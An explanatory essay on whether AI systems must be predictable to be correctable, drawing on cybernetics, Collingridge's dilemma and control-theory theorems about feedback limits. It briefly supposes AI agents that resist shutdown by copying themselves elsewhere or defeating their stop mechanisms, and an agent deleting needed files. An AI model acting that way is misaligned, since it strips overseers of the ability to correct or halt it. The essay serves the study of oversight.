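# Whether an AI system must be predictable to be correctable

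## What it means to predict and to correct an AI system

Correcting an AI system can mean stopping it, undoing what it did or changing how it will behave. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), was already worrying about whether people could correct a machine whose behaviour they could not foresee. He had in mind learning machines that played checkers, whereas today's AI systems run commands on computers, move money and edit software, often with nobody watching each step.

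An operator can correct an AI system's mistake even if nobody foresaw it. One example is a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes a command, runs it on a computer, reads the output and writes the next one. When someone asks the agent to fix a failing test, nobody, including the people who trained the model, can predict its fortieth command. If that command deletes a directory the project needs, the operator can kill the process, restore the directory from a backup, and take away the agent's permission to delete anything outside its own working folder.

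The operator still had to know in advance that killing the process would end the agent's activity, that the agent could not reach the backup, and that a day of lost work was about the worst that could happen on that machine. If the agent had the password to a live customer database, or permission to send email, that last belief would be false. So whether the operator needed to predict the agent depends largely on which kind of advance knowledge "prediction" means.

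### Four senses of "predictable"

Action prediction is knowing in advance which action a system will take, such as its fortieth command. Outcome prediction is knowing where the actions will lead without knowing the actions themselves. A person can do either without the other. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that checkers machines that learned from past games could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen. The programmer could predict a loss but not the machine's moves. With software, the opposite is often true. A developer can read an agent's proposed edit line by line, and so know the action exactly, but have little idea what it will do to a large program. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that even the people actively developing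 a complex system very often do not understand the impact of a change to its code.

A bound is a limit that behaviour will not exceed, and it can be known without predicting the behaviour itself. Bounds are common in older engineering. Manheim and Homewood mention infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges, industrial robots inside safety cages, and automatic flight guidance that pilots may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather. The factory engineer does not need to know where the robot's arm will be at a given moment, only that it cannot reach past the cage.

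Response prediction means knowing how a system will react to an attempt to correct it. An operator might have no idea what an agent will do with a task but still be quite sure what it will do when told to halt. The shutdown problem concerns this kind of prediction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes one version of the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the button press.

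"Control is impossible without prediction" can therefore mean at least four things, which are not equally plausible. The story of the deleted directory is a counterexample to the claim about predicting actions, but not to the claim about bounds, because the operator relied on a bound.

### Stopping, undoing and changing

Correcting a system can likewise mean stopping it, undoing its effects or changing its future behaviour. To stop it, someone needs a working switch and has to reach it in time. Only some effects can be undone. Banks sometimes discover fraud after the money has moved and still reverse the transaction, as Manheim and Homewood note, but nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked password. To change future behaviour, someone needs a way to influence its causes, perhaps through a rule, a permission or another round of training, and some reason to think the change will carry over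 to cases other than the one that went wrong. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "corrective leverage" for the degree to which a limited intervention produces a general change in the learner, rather than a local patch or almost no change.

An operator can have one of these powers without having the others. For example, an operator who restores the directory but changes nothing else may well have to restore it again the next day.

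### Correctable and corrigible

An AI system is correctable if the people around it, using the tools they have, can find and fix its faults before the harm becomes irreversible. Correctability therefore depends on those people and tools as well as on the system. Corrigibility is a property of the system alone, and means that it does not resist, evade or manipulate attempts to correct it.

The AI safety literature adopted "corrigible" in roughly this sense from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases their definition as requiring that the agent shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and not seek to press it itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* takes further requirements from the same paper, including that the agent tends to repair safety measures that break and preserves its programmers'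 ability to correct it as it evolves. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels.

A system can be correctable without being corrigible. For example, if an agent would copy itself to another computer to avoid shutdown but its machine has no network connection, a technician can still pull the plug and restore the disk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, recommends relying on this kind of arrangement: gates and permissions that limit what a system can do before any stop is necessary, and outer layers that work without the agent's cooperation. It also identifies a weak point, which is that an AI, unlike ordinary engineered systems, may model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. It is much harder to be sure that containment will withstand a resisting agent's search for gaps than that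 a safety cage will withstand a robot arm's strength.

In the less familiar reverse case, a system does not resist correction, but people still cannot correct it. For example, a purchasing program could halt whenever anyone told it to, yet place ten thousand non-refundable orders in the second before anyone looked. Nobody could correct it in time. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* considers a subtler version, in which systems modify themselves and lose the capacity to learn from human correction. People keep correcting such a system, but the corrections stop having any effect. The paper calls this condition "structural incorrigibility", a wider use of the word than the one above, since the system does not resist.

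### Wiener's case for foresight

Wiener argued that people may understand a machine too late to correct it. He granted that they might, sooner or later, understand the elements of any machine they build. But if that understanding comes long after the machine has finished its task, it can't prevent anything, just as a driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. He was arguing against a reassuring idea of his day, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it, so people can always step in and change its course.

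Wiener stressed information more than the off switch. He wrote that human action is feedback action, meaning that people choose each intervention based on what they have observed so far. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Someone who has a working switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing is in a similar position. Wiener's other examples were the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

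Wiener famously concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Foresight here takes the place of correction. Wiener had just described machines whose tactics surprised their makers, so he cannot have meant foresight of actions. He was asking for something closer to outcome prediction, where if the aim is right, even unforeseen moves should lead to an acceptable result.

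Wiener's argument applies only when its condition is met, and his examples meet it to very different degrees. In the bottle factory, nothing happens fast. The owner could have shut the line on any day of those six months, and a weekly count of the warehouse would have shown him the glut. He was ruined by detection delay, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone able to act on it learns of it. A monitor (a person or program that watches a system and can raise an alarm or halt it) would have shortened the delay even if no one had predicted the glut.

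In Wiener's example of push-button war, by contrast, a mistake could not be corrected afterwards. He observed that a learning machine could not train on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

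### Collingridge's case for correction

Twenty years later David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, started from the opposite end in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have them and are able to change it. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see these effects, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them means changing much else, a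 condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions in the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act. Collingridge thought people could not get the knowledge early, so he focused on keeping late changes inexpensive. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake costs little and they can soon correct it. This is closer to "correctable" as defined above. He was describing decisions and did not consider that the technology might resist. He gave three rules, which he considered equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open.

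Much of what makes a technology hard to correct is visible from the start. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the warning signs that Collingridge applied to nuclear power, the US space shuttle and other cases: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings.

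Croy disagrees, because correctability costs money and deciding how much to spend on it requires an estimate of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring for air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. Croy says that under complete ignorance, people have no reason to prefer one path of development over another and may as well choose at random. This last step seems too strong, since someone who has no idea which mistakes are coming can still see that a reversible choice is better than an irreversible one at a similar price. But the rest of the objection holds. The coding agent's operator paid for nightly backups of one machine because they had a rough idea of what could go wrong there and how badly. They had to make some prediction about severity, but they didn't have to predict which command would do the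 damage.

Genus and Stirling's main criticism of Collingridge concerns power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to be able to expose its faults and force a change of course. But he did not say how to identify those people, include them in the decision, or make sure they have any influence when more powerful interests are involved. Genus and Stirling also doubt that his preference for small, reversible steps suits problems such as climate change, which call for large, urgent ones. The criticism about power also applies to AI. An applicant whom a benefits agency's software wrongly flags for fraud may know of the error the same afternoon but cannot switch the software off. Detection delay therefore lasts until someone who can switch it off learns of the error.

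### Preventing failures and repairing them

Wiener and Collingridge were partly discussing different tasks, which Manheim and Homewood distinguish as control and oversight. Control acts before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either works at the level of policy and governance or reviews events afterwards, and it mostly detects failures, remedies them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. The boundary depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. A production line with a human inspector at the end can count as one system with a person inside its control loop, or as an automated line under outside oversight.

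The two jobs require different knowledge. Control needs either clearly defined limits or human judgement on the spot. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers have to set its limits beforehand. For those limits to suffice without a human, engineers need a formal description of every situation in which the limits must apply. This requires a lot of advance knowledge, even though engineers only have to bound the system's behaviour, not forecast it. Manheim and Homewood think nobody can meet this requirement where the context changes or the system's scope of action is open-ended, which fairly describes how people use general-purpose agents.

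After-the-fact oversight requires less. Reviewers must be able to detect failures, and if they are also to repair them, they need a way to reverse or soften the consequences before they spread. They do not need to forecast what the system will do, but they do need to understand its failures well enough to recognise them. Manheim and Homewood observe that a second reviewer can make up for a careless one, but that further review does not help when the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure at all. How much understanding they need depends on the failure. A missing directory is easy to recognise as a fault whatever command removed it, while a subtle security hole in ten thousand lines of new code is hard to recognise.

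So people may well be able to repair a system's failures without predicting them, yet be unable to prevent them. How adequate repair alone is depends on the harm. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure of supervision, the product of the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If, to use invented figures, a scheme covers 90 per cent of cases, detects 80 per cent of the failures in them and fixes half of those it detects, it repairs 36 per cent of all failures. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant. Manheim and Homewood judge passive, after-the-fact oversight insufficient by itself where accidents can kill people or an AI system might escape control altogether.

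Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, someone can be in control without directly controlling any AI system, and can lose control through AI far below superhuman ability. The researchers think control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system they use must have enough variety, meaning the capacity to counter whatever disturbances its surroundings produce. And the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with one another and with the whole.

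Chin and colleagues use a thermostat as their running example. It will fail if it measures the temperature only once a year, however powerful the heater, or if the heater is too weak for a blizzard, however often it measures. Neither failure comes from a bad weather forecast. The engineer who chooses the heater needs a rough bound on how cold it can get, and the feedback loop responds to the weather as it arrives. However, Chin and colleagues argue that whoever or whatever makes the decisions must have a model of the environment it acts on that is good enough to work out the effects of its interventions now and in the future. They base this on a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970.

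## Theorems that a controller must contain a model

The theorem behind that argument comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Like Chin and colleagues, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relies on such results, in his case to argue that people cannot control superintelligent AI. But the proofs establish much less than the title claims. In everyday use, a model lets people work out what will happen next, so if the title were true in that sense, nobody could regulate a system without being able to predict it. A room thermostat is a good test of each result, since it regulates temperature without forecasting anything.

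### Counting responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, had started from a simpler idea, the law of requisite variety, which he set out in a 1956 textbook. Under this law, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Suppose a disturbance can take four values and the regulator has two responses, A and B. The letters in the table are the outcomes.

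| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q |
| 2 | q | p |
| 3 | r | s |
| 4 | s | r |

One of the best schemes uses A against 1 and 3 and B against 2 and 4, which leaves two possible outcomes, p and r. No scheme can leave only one, because each outcome appears once in each of the two columns and so can cover at most two of the four rows.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the general rule as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E) is the variety left in the variables that matter, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the variety absorbed by a passive buffer, such as the insulation in a heated room. The subtraction works if variety is measured in bits. In the table, 2 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of response leaves 1 bit, or two outcomes.

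A thermostat can only turn a heater on or off, while the weather has endlessly many states. It still works, partly because the room doesn't have to stay at exactly one temperature, and partly because the thermostat can switch many times a day, and a day's pattern of switching has far more variety than a single setting.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. Switching a machine off often breaks that assumption. Killing the coding agent's process ends its activity whatever its fortieth command was, and restoring the backup brings back the same directory whichever command destroyed it. In the table, such a response would be a column with the same letter in every row. So the variety of things an agent might do does not by itself mean that its operator needs an equal variety of corrections. The operator still needs different remedies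 for failures that no single remedy covers, since a kill switch will not reverse a payment.

To follow the scheme above, the regulator must also tell odd disturbances from even ones, and its designer must have known what each response would do. The regulator can do this by detecting each disturbance when it arrives, without forecasting it. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's textbook, notes that he also considered systems too large for anyone to specify fully, which people must regulate without complete knowledge of them.

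### What Conant and Ashby proved

Fourteen years later, Conant and Ashby asked how a regulator should choose among its responses. In their set-up, the state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together determine an outcome, Z. At an airport, for example, S might be the positions and fuel levels of the aircraft, R the events in the control tower, and Z what happens to the flights.

They defined successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), as small as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out, regardless of whether they are good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a tutorial on the AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a thermostat that almost always heats a room to 350 °F, which would score very well.

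To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution more lopsided, which lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses in this way. If the four disturbances in the table are equally likely, the scheme above has an entropy of 1 bit, but tossing a coin between A and B whenever disturbance 1 arrives would raise it to about 1.41 bits.

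An optimal regulator might still alternate between two responses to the same state that lead to the same outcome. Dropping one of them simplifies the regulator without changing the outcome. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. They use "model" to mean only this mapping from the system's states (S) to the regulator's responses (R).

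That result is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects to the word "model", because a regulator that only copied the system's state to its output would count as one, however complicated the system was. Even a regulator that ignores the system can meet the theorem's definition of a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a (constant) function of where the hole is, but it doesn't model anything.

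Wentworth also points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. He repairs this by giving the regulator only partial data. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from that data and used those probabilities to choose its response, though it need not do this internally.

Wentworth needs four conditions to conclude that a regulator must hold a model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions. Its information has to arrive in stages, so that it must store some before deciding. Memory has to be scarce enough that it stores as little as possible. And later information must be able to present it with so many different decision problems that any difference in its estimate of the system could matter. A thermostat is far from meeting these conditions because it acts on the current temperature and has almost nothing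 to remember.

It is also unclear whether the original theorem covers thermostats. Conant and Ashby thought it did, but they called the thermostat's method "error-controlled regulation" and considered it primitive. Such a regulator reacts only after the outcome has started to go wrong, so it can never remove all the variation. They gave a cow in a stream of icy air as an example of better regulation. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools.

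In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway argues that the theorem does not apply to thermostats because they sense the outcome rather than the state of the system. Others reply that it can apply if one splits the feedback loop into time steps. Either way, an ordinary thermostat lets the temperature drift by a degree or two, so it is not optimal and the theorem does not require it to be a model.

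Kennaway also notes that a controller heating a room without an indoor thermometer would need the outdoor temperature, how well the walls conduct heat, the heater's power and the number of people and pets in the room. With a thermometer, it needs almost none of this information because it can use feedback instead of prediction, although the room has to get slightly cold before the heater comes on.

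### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) sets out its conditions. The system under control, called the plant, must respond linearly and by laws that do not change over time. A separate linear system, the exosystem, must generate the disturbances and target values without any influence from the controller. The controller must be able to stabilise the plant using what it can measure. It must also drive the error to exactly zero in the long run, even if the plant's properties shift slightly. Under these conditions, the controller must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

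The simplest case is a steady disturbance. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the target is 20 °C, and each kilowatt of heating keeps the room 10 °C warmer. The controller supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree by which the room falls short. Holding the room at 20 °C would take 2 kilowatts, but the controller supplies no heat at 20 °C because there is no shortfall. The room therefore settles at about 18.2 °C. A controller that supplied ten times as much heat per degree would bring it to about 19.8 °C, still short of the target. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains that feedback without an internal model can shrink the final error only by reacting very strongly.

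An integrator removes the error completely. It adds up the error over time, and the controller sets the heat according to the running total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the heater is supplying 2 kilowatts. If the temperature outside drops to −10 °C, the total will grow until the heater supplies 3 kilowatts, even though nobody forecast the cold.

The integrator counts as a model because it follows the same equation as the disturbance. A steady disturbance w satisfies dw/dt = 0, and when there is no error, the integrator's total x satisfies dx/dt = 0. If the outdoor temperature also rises and falls sinusoidally over the day, that part of the disturbance satisfies d²w/dt² = −ω²w, where ω is the frequency. To cancel it, the controller also needs an oscillator that follows the same equation when the error is zero. The engineer must know the frequency in advance,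 but not the size of the swing or when it will peak, because feedback adjusts the oscillator to match. The engineer needs to know only enough about the room to keep the loop stable.

So the principle requires advance knowledge only of the disturbance's general pattern, and only for a controller that must eliminate error entirely. Ruffini notes that a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, and that the temperature it controls keeps cycling around the target. Because the thermostat does not regulate temperature exactly, the principle does not require it to contain a model. It is still good enough for someone who is happy with a room between 20 and 22 °C.

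Wonham later extended the principle from linear equations to sets and functions. This version covers many more systems but still relies on demanding assumptions, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. One is that the controller must run without further input once the system is on target. A controller that only has to stay within a margin in noisy conditions breaks this assumption, because it has to keep reacting to the noise. Another assumption is that the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else, including the controller, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice. Wonham described the principle as capturing only a primitive kind of intelligence, and left adaptation and learning as open questions.

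### Models that predict nothing

Thobani argues that even where the principle applies, what it calls a model may not be one. His main example is a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the wheel, and once the ground is flat, the frame stays level. He shows that this meets the conditions of Wonham's general version of the principle. But the spring only registers the ground's height at each moment, without predicting it, because the ground is pushing on it.

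Thobani argues that a controller can keep matching its environment while out of contact with it and still not contain a model, using the example of a rock on a beach. Depending on its height, the first wave leaves the rock either up the beach or on the seabed. The rock stays there, and radioactive decay inside it acts as a clock. If the waves alternate regularly between high and low, the rock's position and clock together determine the height of every later wave. Grouped in the right way, the rock's states therefore mirror the waves, but nobody could read a wave's height from the rock without already knowing the pattern. Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that someone or something can use.

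This is a strong objection to citing the general principle as proof that brains or AI systems must contain world models, but it is weaker against the original linear version. The integrator's total corresponds to how much heat is needed to offset the weather, and the controller uses that total to set the heater. If an engineer removes the integrator, the error returns. The integrator seems to be a model in a minimal sense, since it embodies the assumption that the disturbance will stay constant, but nobody could use it to forecast a cold night.

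In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that models can be trivial and prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator. They define success as staying within a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C. A regulator is good if it and its environment have some collection of joint states, all within the good set, that they never leave once in it. They prove that a regulator is good exactly when an observer can consistently attribute to it beliefs that update correctly with each new sensor reading and always imply that the goal is currently met.

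For example, a thermostat might switch the heater on below 20 °C and off above 22 °C. Suppose the room always warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off, and its temperature never changes by more than half a degree between readings. If the room starts in range, its temperature is between 19.5 and 22 °C whenever the thermostat is in its "on" state, and between 20 and 22.5 °C whenever it is "off". An observer can treat those ranges as the thermostat's beliefs.

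Such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem covers both a doorstop, whose only "belief" never changes, and, at the other extreme, a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue and probably reflect what the detective really knows. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. The theorem guarantees that someone can describe a successful regulator in terms of a model, but the designer may not have needed that model to build it. They prove the theorem only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and say that extending it to random systems is not straightforward.

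Ruffini offers another definition, on which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator lets us describe the world more briefly. He argues that the more a regulator simplifies what happens, compared with having no regulator, the more likely it is that the regulator and the world share information. By this standard, even the on/off thermostat has a very compressed model, which includes the fact that heating raises the temperature.

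### What an overseer would have to know

Suppose these theorems applied to a person overseeing an AI agent. Under the law of requisite variety, the overseer would need enough different remedies to cover every kind of failure, and so would need a rough idea of the kinds of damage possible. Under Conant and Ashby's theorem, the best simple overseer would follow a fixed rule for responding to what the agent is doing now. Under the internal model principle, an overseer who wanted to eliminate errors entirely would need to know the pattern they follow over time, though not their size. None of the theorems would require the overseer to know the agent's next action in advance.

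An overseer rarely meets the theorems' conditions. Conant and Ashby's proof requires that the regulator observe the system perfectly. One commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* tried applying the theorem to the European Union's regulation of AI and found that this condition fails, because regulators depend on companies' self-assessments and opaque disclosures and take years to write laws.

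Wentworth's version assumes an optimal decision-maker that stores as little as possible, whereas an operator can easily keep a complete log and consult it when something goes wrong. The internal model principle assumes that the source of the disturbances does not react to the controller, so an AI agent that responds to its overseer's corrections cannot be that source. The agent could be the plant, the system being controlled, but then its responses would have to be linear and follow laws that never change, which is unrealistic for a language model.

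So the theorem that Chin and colleagues cite does not imply their requirement that whoever makes the decisions must be able to work out what their interventions will do. A weaker version is plausible without any theorem. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it turns the heater on when the room is hot, makes every error worse. An overseer likewise has to know roughly what a correction will do, for example that revoking a permission will stop the agent from using it. This is a modest form of the response prediction described earlier.

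Feedback also has the drawback Conant and Ashby identified, that something has to go wrong first. This hardly matters when a deleted directory has a backup. In Wiener's push-button war, people could not rely on feedback alone. They would need to know enough about the causes of failure to act before it happens, as the cow's skin does.

Between those extremes, successful control depends largely on how far the system can stray before the next observation. The thermostat above kept the room within range only because the temperature never moved by more than half a degree between readings. If the temperature could jump by ten degrees, the same thermostat would fail, however well its designer understood heating.

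## Theorems on how much unknown behaviour feedback can correct

Control theorists have worked out how much unknown behaviour a system can have before no controller could correct it. Lei Guo, a control theorist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveys several of these limits in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*. They apply to every feedback law, meaning every rule for choosing the next input from what the controller has observed so far.

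### Controlling an unknown function

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied about the simplest system that is worth calling unknown:

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

Here yₜ is the state at step t, a single number. The controller chooses the input uₜ, and w is bounded noise. The only advance knowledge of the function f is a limit L on how steep it is, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c for some constant c and any two states x and y. Because c lets f jump, L measures how strongly the system can drive distant states apart, not how irregular f is at small scales.

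If L is below 1, the state stays bounded without any controller. Xie and Guo proved that a single feedback law keeps every such system bounded when L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, every feedback law fails for some function within the limit L.

A simple controller achieves this by finding the past state nearest to the present one and assuming that f has the same value at both. Suppose the state was once 4, the controller added −3, and the next state was 6. Then f(4) is 9, give or take the noise. If the state is now 5, the controller estimates that f(5) is also 9. With L = 2 and no jumps, the true value is between 7 and 11. The controller therefore subtracts 9, adds the target value, and misses the target by at most 2 plus the noise.

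When the nearest past state is very close to the current one, the estimate is good and the controller steers toward the user's target. Otherwise it steers toward the middle of the range of states visited so far. Xie and Guo explain that this is meant to keep the next state near a past one, because the accuracy of the next estimate depends on that distance.

The constant comes from how fast that range can grow. Without noise or jumps, if the newest state lands a distance dₙ outside the range visited before, the nearest earlier state is dₙ away, so the controller's next miss can be as large as L × dₙ. The controller aims for the middle of the range, which now has width W, so the next state can land outside the range by L × dₙ − W/2. Each overshoot also increases W by its own size, which gives dₙ₊₁ = (L + ½)dₙ − L dₙ₋₁. The table gives the worst overshoots for a system that starts at 0 and then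 moves to 1.

| Overshoot | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| Fourth | 1.375 | 12.6 |
| Fifth | none, the state lands inside | 26.9 |

With L = 2, the range of visited states stops growing at a width of about 5.6. No gap between those states is wider than 1.75, so the controller's error never again exceeds 1.75, which is too little to carry the state from the middle of the range to its edge. With L = 3, the overshoots keep roughly doubling. The threshold for L in this equation is exactly 3/2 + √2, and Xie and Guo show that no other feedback law can raise it.

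This is a clear case of correction without action prediction. The controller never fully learns f and does not use the value of L. People need to know a bound on L, that it is below 2.91, only to trust the guarantee.

The theorem guarantees only that the state will stay within some bound, which may be large and is not specified in advance. In the example with L = 2, the range ended up more than five times as wide as the first move. If harm became irreversible at three times that move, the controller would have failed by any practical standard while still satisfying the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the controller can act at every step, with unlimited force and no delay.

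Knowing more about the system raises the limit. Xie and Guo found a higher critical value for functions with a known symmetry, where seeing f(x) also reveals f(−x). Guo also describes a system whose growth law is known except for one multiplier. If the state grows roughly as its b-th power, feedback can stabilise it for any b below 4. When b is 4 or more, every feedback law leaves some chance that the state will grow faster than exponentially. The system would be easy to control for any b without noise, but noise makes even the best estimate of the multiplier slightly wrong, and the system amplifies that error at every step.

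### Many dimensions

A single number describes most systems poorly. Guo reports that if the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, feedback already cannot stabilise the system at an L of about 1.8.

The limit falls much further when the state consists of many numbers. In a recent preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, Liu (2026) proves that a sharp limit exists for every number of dimensions. It is at least 1.4 in two dimensions, below 1.141 in 100 and below 1.01975 in 1,000. A system with L below 1 needs no controller, so feedback in 1,000 dimensions raises the tolerable steepness by less than 2 per cent.

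When the system's state is a single number, the states visited so far span an interval, and the controller soon has an observation near any point inside it. In 1,000 dimensions, the system can keep moving in directions where the controller has no nearby observations.

This result means that feedback alone can't be relied on to control a large system when we know only a limit on its steepness. But it is a worst-case result, because Liu treats the unknown system as an opponent who sees each input and then chooses the most damaging response the limit allows. Real systems usually have structure that rules out most of those responses. An engineer who knows some of that structure can do better, but only by relying on more advance knowledge than the steepness limit.

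### How often someone has to look

The controllers discussed so far act at every step. In practice, a system keeps running between checks, and the delay in detection limits what feedback can do. Xue and Guo (2002), in *On Limitations of the Sampled-Data Feedback for Nonparametric Dynamical Systems*, considered a state x that drifts continuously at an unknown rate f(x), where |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c. The controller measures the state every h units of time and holds the control input constant between measurements.

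Guo's survey reports that a single controller can keep every such system bounded if L × h is below log 4, about 1.39, and that no controller can if L × h exceeds 7.53.

These numbers are easier to read as doubling times. An error that grows at rate L doubles every 0.693/L units of time, so log 4 corresponds to two doublings. Suppose an uncorrected error doubles at most once every ten minutes. Then checks less than 20 minutes apart are enough, but checks more than about 109 minutes apart cannot be enough. With a check every two hours, the error in the worst system within the limit grows about fourfold between checks, whatever the controller does.

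Later work narrowed the gap between those figures. Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014) report in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* that an earlier paper by Ren and Guo lowered the upper figure from 7.53 to about 4.757, or 69 minutes in the example. The lower figure was still log 4, so these results do not settle whether a suitable controller exists for an interval between 20 and 69 minutes.

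The operator needs to know how fast an error can grow, but not which error will occur. For some errors, L is zero. A faulty purchasing program that can place at most ten orders a minute adds to the damage at a constant rate, so the theorem allows any interval between checks, although the loss can still grow by ten orders a minute until the next one. L is above zero when existing damage makes further damage grow faster, as when a malicious program copies itself to other computers, which then copy it to more.

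Exact knowledge of a system does not always make up for checking it only at intervals. Ren and colleagues cite another result of Xue and Guo's, on systems that receive random shocks and whose drift grows faster than linearly with the state. For one class of these systems, no controller that measures the state only at intervals can guarantee stability, even if the drift function is known exactly and the measurements are very frequent.

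A correction can also do damage if it continues after it is no longer needed. *High-Probability Sampled-Data Stabilization of General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies a controller that applies the input −2x − x³, where x is the system's state. At x = 10, the input is −1,020. A controller that measured x continuously would weaken this input as x fell, but one that held it constant for 0.2 units of time would send x from 10 to about −194 if nothing else acted on it. The paper accepts stability with high probability, rather than certainty, given frequent enough checks.

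### A system that switches between two modes

The result in Guo's survey that bears most directly on prediction concerns a system that changes its behaviour without warning. At each step the system multiplies its state by a gain, which is A₁ in one mode and A₂ in the other. It then receives the controller's input and some noise. With probability p it switches modes before the next step. The controller knows both gains and p, but it cannot see which mode the system is in. Feedback can keep the average squared state bounded if, and only if,

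(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1.

When the state is large compared with the noise, the controller can tell from the last move which mode the system was just in. The system is still in that mode with probability 1 − p and has switched with probability p. The controller does best by cancelling the average of the two gains, weighted by these probabilities. If D is the gap between the gains, the remaining error is pD times the state if the system has not switched and (1 − p)D times the state if it has. The average squared error is therefore (1 − p)p²D² + p(1 − p)²D² = p(1 − p)D² times the squared state. The average squared state shrinks when p(1 − p)D² is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

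| Gap between the gains | Switching probabilities that feedback can handle |
|---|---|
| Under 2 | Any |
| 2.5 | Below 0.20 or above 0.80 |
| 3 | Below about 0.13 or above about 0.87 |
| 4 | Below about 0.07 or above about 0.93 |
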